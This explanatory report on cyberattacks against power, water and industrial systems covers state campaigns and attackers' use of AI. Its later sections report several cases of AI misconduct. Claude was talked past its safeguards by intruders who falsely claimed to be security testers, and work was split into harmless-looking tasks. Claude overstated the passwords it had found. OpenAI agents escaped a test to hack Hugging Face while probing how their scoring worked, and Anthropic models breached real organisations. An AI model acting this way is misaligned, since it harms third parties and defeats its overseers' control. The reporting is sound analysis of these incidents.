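The blackout shows how far a small disturbance can spread, but it doesn't show that an intruder could easily repeat it. The grid was already unstable that morning, and an attacker would have to find it in a similar state or destabilize it first.

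### The cost in lives and money

The blackout affected about 60 million people, according to Linnert and colleagues. Restoring power was slow because most power stations need electricity to start. Engineers began with gas and hydroelectric stations that can start without it, and with power from France and Morocco. Spain had about half its supply back by 23:00 and nearly all of it by 07:00 the next day. The Government of Spain says restoration ended at 14:36 that day, 26 hours after the collapse.

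*Blackout in Spain*, by Castro-Delgado, Azeli and colleagues (2025), uses official information, press reports and accounts from ambulance staff to describe how the power failure affected other services. Traffic lights went out, which caused many minor accidents and slowed ambulances. Fire crews had to free people from lifts. Most filling stations couldn't pump fuel. Mobile networks were overloaded or failed as their batteries ran down, so some calls to the emergency number never connected. None of Spain's ambulance services had a plan for a blackout. People who depended on oxygen machines or ventilators at home went to hospitals that had generators, and at least one person died when a home ventilator stopped.

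Officials in the two countries reported eight deaths. Four involved fires or carbon monoxide poisoning from the candles, heaters and generators people use when the power is out. The full toll was probably higher, though it's hard to say by how much. *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout* (Konstantinoudis and Riou, 2026) used death records from 2010 to 2024 to estimate how many people would have died that week anyway, adjusting for temperature, public holidays and the Covid-19 pandemic. It estimated that Spain had about 167 more deaths than expected over the day of the blackout and the next two, with a plausible range of 28 to 300. Women aged 85 and over accounted for much of the increase.

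Portugal had no clear increase in deaths, and neither did Spain over the full week. Konstantinoudis and Riou suggest that some very frail people may have died a few days earlier than they would have otherwise. García-García, León-Gómez and colleagues had earlier estimated a similar number for Spain, 147 extra deaths over three days, in *Exploring all-cause mortality surveillance during the Iberian Peninsula power outage* (2025), but their range included zero. Both teams counted the same deaths, so their results support each other less than they appear to.

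Estimates of the economic cost differ by a factor of four:

- The business lobby CEOE estimated 1.6 billion euros, or 0.1% of Spain's annual output, the day after the blackout.
- Spain's economy minister gave a preliminary upper limit of 800 million euros, half from lower consumer spending and half from lost industrial production, as Catalan News' *Spain estimates blackout losses at up to €800m* (2025) reported.
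- CaixaBank Research estimated a net loss of less than 400 million euros over the quarter.

Much of the gap probably comes from postponed purchases. A family that couldn't shop on Monday could shop on Wednesday, and the minister said that shops had already recovered over 130 million euros of their losses by then. The lower figures seem more believable for the economy as a whole, though the meat industry put its own losses at up to 190 million euros, partly because fridges lost power.

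### How often cyberattacks have physical effects

Cyberattacks rarely do anything like this. Ginter and colleagues counted 57 worldwide in 2025 that had physical consequences, down from 76 in 2024. To be included, an attack had to meet these criteria:

- Someone carried it out deliberately, so accidents and software faults don't count.
- It had a physical effect, such as a production delay, damaged equipment, a spill or an injury.
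- It hit manufacturing, building automation, heavy industry, transport or critical industrial infrastructure. Hospitals, shops and telephone networks don't count.
- The details are public, and the team is highly confident that the case meets the other criteria.

The report is a joint project of ICS STRIVE, which keeps a public list of incidents, and Waterfall Security Solutions, which sells hardware to protect industrial networks. The report recommends such hardware and links to Waterfall's products, so the company gains if readers are worried. The count is more credible than that might suggest, because the report lists every incident so that others can check it and opens with the fall in attacks. Peterson (2026), in *number of cyber incidents with a physical impact down in 2025*, an independent commentary, praises the report for both. He also warns against reading much into percentages.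 The report highlights a doubling of attacks by states and hacktivists (politically motivated hackers), but the number rose only from 7 to 14, and attacks by states alone fell from 6 to 3.

The true number of attacks is certainly higher, because many victims say nothing in public. But the definition is broad. It includes a container ship that ran aground because its satellite navigation was jammed, and a 15-year-old who logged in to a shipping website and rerouted several vessels. It also includes attacks that reached only office computers, if production stopped as a result. In past years, intruders interfered directly with OT in only about 30% of cases. In another 30% or so, companies shut their plants as a precaution, and in a further 30% the plant depended on an office system that had failed. For most attacks in 2025, too little information is public to tell which of these happened.

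Most of these attacks stopped work without destroying anything. At least 23 of the 57 were ransomware, in which criminals lock a company's computers and demand payment. The first twelve incidents on the list, from January to late March, are all delays, diversions or shutdowns. Newspapers came out late or in shorter editions, a British book printer closed eight factories for over 12 days, and a South African poultry company stopped processing chickens for a week. Only seven of the year's attacks hit oil and gas, water, electricity, or metals and mining. In one of the more alarming cases, hacktivists opened a Norwegian dam's floodgates through controls exposed to the internet.

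The count also excludes some damage. In December 2025, attackers disabled control devices at Polish wind and solar sites, but Ginter and colleagues treated this as a near miss and left it out because the power stayed on. That is strange, since their criteria mention damaged equipment.

A stoppage can still do serious economic damage. An attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover, apparently ransomware, closed its British factories for more than a month and cost the UK economy an estimated 2.5 billion dollars. Even the business lobby's estimate for the Iberian blackout was lower, at about 1.8 billion dollars. The two estimates used different methods, so the comparison is rough, but an attack on a company's computers can apparently do as much financial harm as a day without electricity in two countries. The blackout differed in that it harmed people who had nothing to do with the companies involved,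 such as the patients on ventilators.

Attackers may hold back partly because they don't want to cause physical harm. Paddy Harrington, an analyst quoted in TechTarget's *OT attacks shift from recon to physical control, raising stakes*, argues that criminals want money and that injuring people is bad for business, while states have to consider retaliation. The security vendor Dragos believes this restraint is weakening. It reports that several groups of intruders now study how a plant's control loops work, and takes this as a sign that they have orders to prepare for action.

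Neither argument applies to accidents. Fear of retaliation doesn't prevent them, and the count of 57 incidents excludes them by design. The Iberian blackout isn't in the count, and a plant shutdown caused by a mistake by the plant's own AI agent wouldn't be either.

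## Which states have attacked infrastructure, and what were they after?

Russia and Iran have used cyberattacks to interfere with physical equipment in other countries. The United States and Israel have done the same, according to detailed press reports that neither government has confirmed. China has broken into American power, water and transport companies, but nobody has publicly shown that it damaged anything there.

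These governments had different aims. Some attacks were sabotage, meant to break equipment or cut off supply, and one interfered with a refinery's safety system. China seems to be prepositioning, which means gaining and keeping hidden access so it can disrupt infrastructure later. Iran appears to be using attacks on American controllers to pressure the United States during a conflict.

| Date | Target | Aim | Physical result | Who did it, and how strong is the evidence? |
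|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 2009–2010 (Stuxnet) | Uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, Iran | Sabotage | Perhaps 1,000 broken centrifuges | United States and Israel; strong press reporting, no official admission |
| December 2015 | Three power distributors in Ukraine | Sabotage | Power cuts of up to about six hours | Russian military intelligence; US criminal charges |
| December 2016 | Substation near Kyiv | Sabotage | Power cut of about an hour | Russian military intelligence; US criminal charges |
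| 2017 (Triton) | Refinery in Saudi Arabia | Disabling a safety system | Two emergency shutdowns | Russian state institute; US sanctions and criminal charges |
| 2019 or earlier onwards (Volt Typhoon) | US communications, energy, transport and water | Prepositioning | None known | China; joint finding by US and allied agencies, which China denies |
| December 2025 | Wind and solar farms and two heat and power plants in Poland | Sabotage | Damaged control devices, one turbine briefly stopped | Russia; EU and UK statements, but experts disagree about which agency |
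| From March 2026 | Controllers in US public services, water and energy | Wartime pressure | Disruption at some sites | Iran-affiliated group; finding by seven US agencies |
| July 2026 | Water systems in Minnesota and other US states | Probably wartime pressure | One plant stopped for about 90 minutes; flooding and lost pressure elsewhere | Iran suspected; preliminary intelligence view |

Criminal charges are only accusations. None of the Russians charged over these attacks has stood trial, so no court has tested the evidence.

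### Stuxnet and the centrifuges

The Natanz plant enriches uranium in centrifuges, tall cylinders that spin uranium gas very fast to separate its lighter atoms from its heavier ones. Malicious software called Stuxnet reached the plant's controllers and occasionally changed the speed of the centrifuges, which strained them until some broke. Meanwhile, it showed the operators recordings of normal readings, so engineers saw machines failing but had no obvious reason to suspect the controls. Falsifying measurements so that an operator or control system misjudges the process is called false data injection.

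The Institute for Science and International Security, a research group in Washington, estimated in 2010 that Stuxnet might have destroyed about 1,000 of the plant's roughly 9,000 centrifuges. The number is uncertain because this type of centrifuge often broke down anyway. Iran installed replacements within months, and enrichment continued. Stuxnet also spread to about 100,000 computers, mostly in Iran, but it interfered with machinery only where it detected the arrangement of equipment used at Natanz.

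The New York Times reported in 2012 that Stuxnet was a joint American and Israeli operation to slow Iran's nuclear programme, partly as an alternative to an Israeli air strike.

### Two power cuts in Ukraine

On 23 December 2015, intruders took over operators' screens at three Ukrainian power distributors and opened breakers at about thirty substations. ThaiCERT's *Sandworm Hackers Target Polish Power Plants Using DynoWiper Malware* (2026) reports that more than 230,000 people were affected. US investigators counted about 225,000 customers, and since one customer is often a whole household, the number of people was probably higher.

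The attackers also disabled equipment that linked the control rooms to the substations, so operators couldn't close the breakers remotely and crews had to drive out and close them by hand. Most people had power again within a few hours, but the companies needed months to get their control systems working properly. The outage would have lasted longer if crews hadn't been able to operate the substations by hand.

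A year later, in 2016, attackers hit a single transmission substation north of Kyiv, and about a fifth of the city lost power for roughly an hour. This time the attackers' software sent the switching commands itself, whereas in 2015 people had operated the breakers remotely.

The security company Dragos argued in 2019 that the second attack was meant to be much worse. According to its analysis, the attackers also tried to disable protective relays, so that the lines would be unprotected when engineers restored the power. The manual recovery that had worked in 2015 could then have damaged equipment. This part of the attack failed because of mistakes in the attackers' software. Dragos inferred the plan from the code, and nobody has confirmed it.

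In October 2020 the United States charged six officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, over both attacks. Security researchers call their unit Sandworm.

### Triton and the refinery's safety system

In 2017 intruders reached the safety instrumented system at a Saudi refinery. Disabling such a system causes no immediate harm, and operators may not notice. But if the pressure or temperature later rises too far, by accident or because the attacker makes it rise, the plant has lost one of its last protections.

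A mistake in the intruders' software, known as Triton, caused a fault in the safety controllers, which shut the plant down as designed. This happened in June and again in August. Engineers took the June shutdown for an equipment problem and discovered the intrusion only after the August one. The refinery was lucky that the software was flawed, but the controllers' design also helped, because a safety system that kept running after an internal fault would have hidden the intrusion for longer.

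The United States imposed sanctions in 2020 on a Russian government research institute, which it said had built the tools for the attack, and in 2022 it unsealed criminal charges against one of the institute's employees. Prosecutors said that the software could have let the attackers damage the refinery and injure people. They didn't establish why Russia would want to attack a refinery in Saudi Arabia. According to the charges, the same man later researched similar refineries in the United States and tried and failed to break into their owner's network. The attackers may therefore have used the Saudi refinery partly to practise.

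### Volt Typhoon and the long wait

In 2023, Microsoft gave the name Volt Typhoon to a group of Chinese state hackers. In February 2024, CISA, the NSA, the FBI and agencies from four allied countries described the group's break-ins at American communications, energy, transport and water organisations. The group had kept its access to some networks for at least five years. It mostly used administrative tools already on the networks, which made its activity look like ordinary maintenance.

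The US agencies concluded with high confidence that the group was preparing to disrupt OT in a major crisis or war. The evidence is indirect. Many victims held little information that would interest a spy, and the intruders collected documents about control equipment. The obvious crisis is a war over Taiwan, in which the United States would need its ports, power and telephone networks to move its forces. China denies involvement.

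Nobody has reported physical damage, so defenders have had to limit what the group might do later. The FBI obtained a court order and removed malware from hundreds of American routers that the group had used to hide where its traffic came from. Victims have also expelled the group from their networks. One victim was the electricity and water department of Littleton, a small town in Massachusetts, where Dragos found that the group had been present for more than 300 days. The agencies can't know how many intrusions they have missed.

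### Poland in the winter of 2025

On 29 December 2025, during snowstorms and freezing weather, attackers hit several Polish energy sites at once. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* from CERT Polska, Poland's national computer emergency team, compares the attacks to arson. The attackers asked for no money and only tried to destroy things.

At 30 or more wind and solar farms, the attackers damaged devices that let grid operators monitor and control the sites remotely. The operators lost contact with the farms, which kept generating. CERT Polska says that the attackers had enough access to put generation at risk, though losing all 30 farms would not have destabilised the national grid that day. Remote access required only a password, and many devices still had the factory default.

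The attackers also struck a large combined heat and power plant that heats the homes of almost half a million customers. Intruders had entered its network by May 2025, although CERT Polska couldn't confirm that the same group was responsible throughout. They stole passwords and focused on computers connected with SCADA. On 29 December they released software designed to destroy data across the network. It had started running on more than 100 machines when a security program detected it altering decoy files and blocked it. The attackers tried a modified version the same day, which also failed, but they did destroy data on at least one server.

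The public learned of another target only in August 2026. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* describes an attack on a smaller heat and power plant that serves about 50,000 residents. At about seven in the morning, the attackers stopped the controllers for a steam turbine and for the system that treats the plant's process water. They also set passwords to keep the staff from restarting the controllers. The staff began recovery work at about half past seven, while the attackers were still in the network. The staff reset the controllers and loaded backup copies of the logic. The outage was short, and no customer lost heat or electricity.

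A contractor was doing maintenance at the plant, so the staff assumed that its engineers had caused the shutdown by mistake and reported it for information only. CERT Polska investigated because it knew about the other attacks that day, and needed more than three months to work out what had happened. Resetting the controllers had shortened the outage but erased their records, and the attackers had destroyed other evidence. According to The Record's *Poland uncovers second heat plant cyberattack that went hidden for months*, investigators could reconstruct the attack only because one router ran older software that kept its records when the attackers reset it.

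The attackers had reached the plant from a wind farm that had no direct relationship with it. Both were connected to a private mobile network that the regional grid operator used to communicate with its sites, and any device on the network could contact any other. Companies in the industry had treated such networks as secure. Nine days before CERT Polska published its analysis, the FBI suggested a private mobile network as one way for American water utilities to isolate their equipment. That can still be good advice, but CERT Polska recommends treating such a network as untrusted and blocking connections between devices on it.

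The Polish and UK governments have described the attacks very differently. The Polish government (2026) said in January that there had been no "blackout or other negative consequences", before anyone had explained the stopped turbine. The UK government's *UK and EU strike Russian cyber networks with new sanctions* claims that the attack could have left 500,000 people without electricity. CERT Polska's findings don't support that figure, which is close to the number of customers who get heat from the large plant. The attackers tried to destroy data there, but CERT Polska reports no commands to the boilers or turbines. Destroying the data might still have disrupted the plant, but that is a weaker claim than the UK government's.

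The evidence that Russia was responsible is strong, but experts disagree about which Russian agency carried out the attack. CERT Polska found that the attackers had used many of the same hijacked servers and routers as a group linked to the FSB, Russia's Federal Security Service. The Hacker News (2026) reported that the security companies ESET and Dragos had reached a different conclusion with moderate confidence. ESET blamed Sandworm, the GRU unit accused of the attacks in Ukraine. CERT Polska considered the destructive software's resemblance to Sandworm's earlier tools too weak to identify the attacker, but it couldn't rule out that Sandworm had taken part.

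On 13 July 2026 the EU, on behalf of all 27 member states, attributed the sabotage to the FSB's 16th Centre, according to the French foreign ministry's *Statement of attribution to Russia of malicious cyber activities targeting France*. Britain also blamed the 16th Centre. Neither government statement sets out the evidence.

### Iran and the exposed controllers

The most detailed official account of the Iranian campaign is *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), by the FBI and six other US agencies. It reports that a group affiliated with Iran had been disrupting programmable logic controllers in local government, water and energy organisations since at least March 2026. The agencies think the attacks increased because of Iran's hostilities with the United States and Israel.

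These controllers were connected directly to the internet with too little protection. The attackers copied the programs that ran on them, then changed or deleted parts of the logic and falsified what operators saw on their screens. At one organisation they left the ordinary logic working but overrode the instructions that kept the process within safe limits. The changes the FBI and CISA identified disabled important shutdown and alarm functions, so equipment could become unsafe without warning to operators.

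Triton was meant to do something similar, but this took much less effort because the protection was part of an ordinary controller. A separate safety system would still have worked, if the site had one. The agencies report disruption and financial loss "in a few cases" and mention no injuries, but they don't explain what prevented worse harm.

In a similar, earlier campaign that began in November 2023, a group that US agencies connect to Iran's Revolutionary Guard broke into at least 75 controllers in the United States, including some in waterworks. The group replaced the controllers' logic with its own, and the FBI and its partners say they still find that code in use.

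On 22 July 2026, the agencies updated their warning. Four days later, an attack began on more than 30 community water systems in Minnesota. It stopped the water plant in the small city of Braham. Straight Arrow News' *Officials suspect Iran is behind cyberattacks on Minnesota’s water* quotes the mayor as saying the city disconnected the affected system, restored a backup and had the plant running again in about 90 minutes. The water tower supplied residents in the meantime. Elsewhere, staff ran equipment by hand. State officials had no indication that any of the water was unsafe to drink.

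The FBI's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026) reports incidents at utilities in at least seven states from 27 July. Some caused flooding or a loss of pressure, which can let untreated groundwater seep into pipes. The harm depended partly on whether the affected controller ran equipment or only monitored it, and on whether staff could take over by hand. The FBI also noticed that outside contractors had set up several victims' networks in similar ways. An attacker who got into one network could therefore try the same approach on the next, which may help explain how one attack reached so many small towns.

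Iran's role in the July attacks is less certain than its role in the earlier ones. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. spy agencies suspect Iran launched cyberattack on Minnesota water facilities* (2026) reported that US intelligence agencies assessed that Iran was probably responsible, but officials called this assessment preliminary. They pointed out that the attackers had demanded no ransom and seemed to want disruption. President Trump rejected the idea and blamed Minnesota for being "grossly incompetent". The FBI's notice doesn't name any country.

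The method doesn't help much to identify the culprit, because many people who don't work for a government could use it. The attackers mainly locked operators out of their devices by changing the devices' addresses and passwords, much as the attackers in Poland had done. An analyst at Dragos called the victims "very low-hanging fruit", because recent attackers had found small utilities with exposed controllers and factory passwords.

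### What a state attacker has that a criminal gang lacks

A criminal gang that hacks a factory usually wants money soon, but a government can pay people to study one plant for years, even if they never use what they learn. Stuxnet took years to develop, and Volt Typhoon kept some of its access for at least five years.

An attacker needs this time mainly to learn how the process works. Breaking into a controller takes computing skill, but destroying a centrifuge also requires knowing which speeds will break it. At the water company, an intruder who knew only computers might switch the pump off, and an operator would soon notice the falling level. An intruder who understood the process might look for a way to damage the pipes while the readings stayed normal.

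Attackers also need equipment on which to rehearse complicated attacks. The New York Times reported in 2011 that Israel had tested Stuxnet on centrifuges like those at Natanz. The security company FireEye concluded that Triton's developers must have had access to hardware and software that few people can get. The attackers who hit Poland had at least prepared some of their tools in advance. The damaged software they loaded onto controllers carried a version number that none of the affected sites used, so CERT Polska thinks they had obtained it elsewhere. But at the smaller plant, they tried to reach some of the motor drives in the wrong way and failed.

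A state may also have a reason to wait, whereas a criminal gang would gain nothing by waiting five years. Defenders usually discover a break-in once the attacker uses it, so a government gets more from hidden access to a power company by saving it for a war.

In its 2026 annual report, Dragos said that several groups had moved on from getting into industrial networks to mapping control loops. They work out which sensor feeds which controller, what the controller commands and which conditions would stop the process. One of these groups is Kamacite, as Dragos calls it. ASIS International's *PM Confirms Poland Stopped Major Cyberattack Targeting its Energy Grid* says Dragos also connects Kamacite to the 2015 and 2016 attacks in Ukraine. Such a map is of little use to intruders who only want to steal business data, so the finding is a reasonable sign that some groups are preparing to cause physical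 effects.

But Dragos sells products and services that detect these intruders, and it benefits when industrial companies are worried. Much of its evidence comes from its own customers and investigations, which outsiders can't check. Dragos also claims that the groups have orders to prepare for action, but this is an inference about what governments have decided. Those governments might want the maps only to have the option to act.

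The need for process knowledge has also helped investigators, because very few organisations could have built Stuxnet and the list of suspects was short. If AI agents could work out from a plant's documents how its process can fail, more people could attempt such an attack, and the skill involved would be weaker evidence of who was responsible.

### Does the fear of retaliation hold states back?

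Many states have the skill to attack infrastructure, but few have caused physical damage. The usual explanation is deterrence. A government that attacks a power grid risks sanctions, a cyberattack in return or even a military response, so it will attack only if it expects to gain more than it loses. NATO has said that a serious cyberattack could trigger its commitment to collective defence. If this explanation is right, states should be most willing to attack when the victim can't retaliate forcefully or when the two countries are already fighting.

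Iran had no easy way to punish the United States or Israel for Stuxnet. Russia was already supporting a war in eastern Ukraine when it attacked the Ukrainian grid. China has apparently kept its access to American infrastructure for years without using it.

However, Volt Typhoon's inactivity is weaker evidence than it looks, because a state saving its access for a war would wait even if it did not fear retaliation. China may also be using the access to deter the United States from entering a war, in which case it would want Washington to know that the threat is real. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that Americans at a private meeting took remarks by Chinese officials as an indirect admission of the intrusions and a warning about US support for Taiwan.

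The attacks on Poland are harder to reconcile with deterrence. Poland belongs to NATO and was not at war with Russia, yet the attackers tried to destroy equipment and data in freezing weather, stopped a turbine and took steps to slow the plant's recovery. Deterrence may still have led them to limit the damage, since they had enough access to the wind and solar farms to threaten generation but didn't interrupt it. It is just as possible that they wanted to do more but didn't know how, and CERT Polska's findings don't settle the question.

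Russia also seems to have faced few consequences. The official attribution came more than six months after the attack. The EU's statement, EEAS's *Cyber / Russia*, announced sanctions on nine people and four organisations, including GRU officers, criminals and hacktivists. Britain sanctioned 24 people and organisations. Neither announcement identifies any of them as part of the FSB's 16th Centre, which both governments blamed for the attack. One of the EU's targets was Z-Pentest, a pro-Russian hacktivist group that had attacked Western water and energy utilities, according to OCCRP's *Spies, Malware, and Blackouts*. The sanctions may inconvenience people who work with Russian intelligence, but they seem unlikely to stop the 16th Centre from trying again. Governments may also have responded in secret, in which case the consequences for Russia were greater than the public record shows.

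The threat of retaliation had lost much of its force against Iran because the country was already in open hostilities with the United States and Israel, and further strikes would have mattered less to it than in peacetime. Jake Braun, a former White House cyber official, told NPR in *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front* that the July attacks looked like "a shot across the bow from Iran". If he is right, Iran used them to deter the United States. It is also hard for a country to threaten to punish an attacker while its leader publicly denies that the attacker was responsible, as the president did.

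The record is compatible with a narrower claim, that fear of retaliation prevents cyberattacks that would kill many people or black out a large country for days. No state is known to have carried out such an attack. But it would also be very difficult, and a state at war may have simpler ways to do the same damage, as Russia has shown by bombing Ukrainian power stations. These cases don't show how much of the restraint comes from fear.

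Utilities therefore have little reason to count on it. The staff at the smaller Polish plant had backups of their controllers' logic, and Braham had a full water tower, both of which would have helped regardless of what the attackers feared.

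## What have attackers done with AI against infrastructure?

Intruders have used AI to find a water utility's industrial systems, to write tools that change the memory of factory controllers, and to do much of the work of breaking into companies and government agencies. Nobody has publicly shown that any of these intruders damaged equipment or interrupted power or water supplies. Some AI agents have also broken into real organisations during tests, although nobody had told them to.

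### A water utility in Monterrey

In January 2026, an intruder broke into the office network of the water and drainage utility for the Monterrey area in Mexico. The same person or group was also stealing data from Mexican government bodies. In late February, Gambit Security recovered a large collection of the intruder's files and asked Dragos to help analyse the attack on the utility. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* draws on more than 350 of the files, most of them malicious scripts that AI had written.

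The intruder used Anthropic's Claude to plan the intrusion and to write and run the tools, and OpenAI's GPT models to analyse the collected data and write up the results in Spanish. One of Claude's scripts had 17,000 lines and 49 parts, all based on publicly known techniques. Dragos estimates that Claude did in hours what would normally take days or weeks of programming.

Once inside, the intruder told Claude to explore the utility's internal network. Claude found a server with an industrial gateway, which passes data between control systems and office computers and lets staff monitor and control equipment from a web page. Nobody had mentioned industrial equipment to Claude, and Dragos saw no sign that the intruder knew much about it. Claude still marked the gateway as an important target. It worked out that a single password protected the login page, and it ran a program to guess that password.

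After two rounds of guesses failed, the attacker went back to stealing data, according to SecurityWeek's *Claude AI Guided Hackers Toward OT Assets During Water Utility Intrusion*. Dragos found no evidence that the attacker got into the control systems, so the attack apparently never reached a pump or valve.

Dragos' *AI-Assisted Compromise of Mexican Water Utility with OT Implications* puts most weight on what the AI did "without being asked". That is true only in a narrow sense, because the intruder had told Claude to gather intelligence inside a water company, where a server full of industrial software is an obvious thing to find. A human intruder could have looked up the product's name and learned what it was for in a few minutes, but one who came to steal records might not have bothered.

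Dragos concludes that passwords, firewalls and software fixes will be less and less able to protect plants by themselves, and that utilities also need to monitor their OT networks. Dragos sells products that do this, and in Monterrey a password the attacker couldn't guess was enough by itself. The advice is still reasonable, because a utility can't be sure that every password is good, and a long run of failed logins is easy to spot if somebody is watching.

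Claude's safeguards slowed the intruder only a little. *Claude Used to Hack Mexican Government*, by the security expert Bruce Schneier, quotes a news report that Claude first warned the user about malicious intent, then complied and ran thousands of commands on government networks. The user had claimed to be doing authorised security research. Anthropic later banned the accounts. SC Media reported Gambit's figure of nearly 195 million taxpayer records for the wider theft, but also that Mexico's tax authority and electoral institute had dismissed the reported breach.

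Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' security research team, followed a campaign from April to June 2026 that it appears to treat as a continuation of the one Gambit found. The victims again included municipal water utilities, this time in Mexico and Ecuador, along with a transport organisation and Mexican ministries. Unit 42 describes data theft but no interference with equipment. The attackers were clumsy. On one network they repeatedly failed to copy the files they wanted and went through a series of numbered scripts, each fixing the last. Unit 42 takes this as a sign that AI was writing the scripts. The attackers also left their own AI chat interface open to the internet, where researchers found it.

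### Scripts for Siemens controllers

NSA (2026) announced on 19 August that attackers were using AI to write tools for Siemens S7 controllers, a family of PLCs found in many industries. *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA, 2026) reports that the attackers look for controllers in the United States that are reachable from the internet and have old software or weak passwords. They use AI to write scripts from public information about known flaws, then disguise the scripts as ordinary monitoring software. Their targets include controllers built for safety functions.

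These attackers got closer to machinery than the intruder in Monterrey. The agencies say the attackers have read and written to data blocks, the parts of a controller's memory that hold values its program uses. On the water company's PLC, a data block might hold the depth at which the pump stops. Changing that number could make the tank overflow, but changing an unused value as a test would do nothing. The agencies don't specify what the attackers changed, but they think the attackers are studying their targets and practising to disrupt equipment later.

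The agencies report no plant shutdowns or damage, and they don't name a culprit. *U.S. Agencies Warn of Hackers Actively Attacking Siemens S7 PLCs*, from George Mason University's Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI, likewise describes the activity as mainly reconnaissance and testing.

The agencies are certain that AI is "dramatically reducing the technical expertise and time required" to write such tools, but they have published little evidence for this. They don't say how many sites were affected or how they know that AI wrote the scripts, though they may have classified intelligence on both. The scripts also depend on a free software library for communicating with Siemens controllers, so a competent programmer could have written something similar without AI. When Iran-linked attackers broke into American controllers in late 2023, AI agents could do very little of this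 work.

Whether a person or an AI wrote the script makes little difference to a plant owner. The agencies' main advice is to take controllers off the internet, protect them with passwords, install software fixes and check the logic running on them for changes.

### GTG-1002 and the 90% figure

The best-known estimate of how much of an attack AI can carry out comes from an espionage case. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a group that the company calls GTG-1002 and considers to be sponsored by the Chinese state. MITRE, a US non-profit organisation that catalogues attack methods, says only that the group's connection to China is likely. In September 2025, the group used Claude against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a handful of them.

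The attackers had built software that split each intrusion into small tasks and handed them to several copies of Claude. Most of the tasks looked harmless individually. The attackers also told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences, much as the intruder in Mexico did later. An intrusion then went roughly like this:

1. A person chose the target.
2. Claude mapped the target's systems, looked for a weakness and prepared a way to use it.
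3. A person read Claude's report and approved the break-in.
4. Claude broke in, collected passwords and tested where they worked. A person approved their use on the most sensitive systems.
5. Claude searched databases and sorted the contents by their value to a spy.
6. A person decided what to steal.

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the "tactical" work. The group stole information. Its targets included chemical manufacturers, but Anthropic doesn't report that the group reached industrial equipment.

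Many security researchers doubted the estimate, according to Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025) and Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*. Digitpatrox's *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt* reported that some called the whole report "made up". Critics complained that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that other organisations could use to look for the same intruders and check the story. They also pointed out that the group mostly used well-known free tools, which existing security products can probably detect.

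Anthropic's estimate of Claude's share of the work is hard to interpret, even if Anthropic is right about the facts, because it depends on what one counts. In Anthropic's example of finding and using a weakness, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human for two to ten minutes, so the human's share of the time was between about 1% and 14%. Claude sent thousands of requests at busy times, so its share of the activity would be close to 100%. But people chose the targets and approved the break-ins, so they made most of the decisions that mattered. Anthropic could see only what happened inside Claude, so the estimate probably leaves out the work of building the attack software.

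Claude also sometimes claimed to have passwords that didn't work and presented public information as an important discovery, so the attackers had to check its results. Anthropic called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Ten months later, Anthropic reported in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) that the same way of working had spread to criminals and lone hackers. The report covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026. AI carried out or coordinated most of these operations, while people still picked the targets and reviewed the stolen data. In one case, criminals who had broken into an energy company claimed they could remotely control the current in electric-car chargers at customers' homes, but Anthropic doesn't report that they did so.

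If the claim was true, these criminals came closer to physical equipment than any others in the report. The danger to the grid would depend on how many chargers they could reach. A typical home charger draws about 7 kilowatts. An intruder would need to switch on roughly 50,000 at once, each with a car ready to charge, to match the 355 megawatts of generation that disconnected first in the Spanish blackout. Fewer might still overload a neighbourhood's cables.

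### Break-ins that nobody ordered

In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills and had meant to keep them isolated. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board that OpenAI hadn't authorised. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to find out how the test's scoring program worked.

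Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during tests that its staff had set up incorrectly. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reported that the incidents dated back to April. One model, Mythos 5, published a malicious software package in a public library that programmers download from, and the package ran on 15 systems.

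These incidents are better evidence of autonomy than GTG-1002, because no person chose the victims or approved the break-ins. It is also harder to suspect the AI companies of advertising their products, since both had to admit losing control of a test.

Neither account mentions industrial equipment or shows that agents can damage a power station. Breaking into an internet company takes the computing skills that these models have practised most. The agents were also taking hacking tests. An agent that schedules a water company's pumps has a different task and usually no hacking tools, so it is much less likely to start attacking other computers.

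The incidents matter to utilities because an agent that escapes from a test can reach anything on the internet, including a water company's exposed controller, even if it isn't looking for one. Utilities also download software from public libraries, so a malicious package could reach them even if nobody targeted them.

An accident could also be mistaken for an attack by a foreign state. The agents attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July, and the company disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI worked out only on 20 July, four days after the disclosure, that its agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). If the victim had been an American power company, officials would have had enough time to blame Iran during those four days.

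### Does AI only save time, or does it replace expertise?

Dragos says the Monterrey intruder used familiar techniques, only faster, and that current models provide no novel ways to attack industrial systems. But it also concludes that AI removes the shortage of attackers who understand control systems, which used to protect OT. Far more criminals know how to break into office computers, and AI can now direct them towards industrial targets.

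Both can be true, because an attacker needs several kinds of knowledge, and AI has supplied only some of them so far.

| What the attacker has to know | Example at the water company | What AI has done in documented attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Which computers lead to equipment | The gateway, among many office machines | Found it in Monterrey |
| How to get in | The gateway's password | Failed in Monterrey, but succeeded on office networks elsewhere |
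| How to communicate with a controller | Reading or changing a set point in the PLC | Wrote tools for Siemens controllers, according to US agencies |
| How to cause serious damage | Which changes would harm the pipes before anyone noticed | Nothing known |

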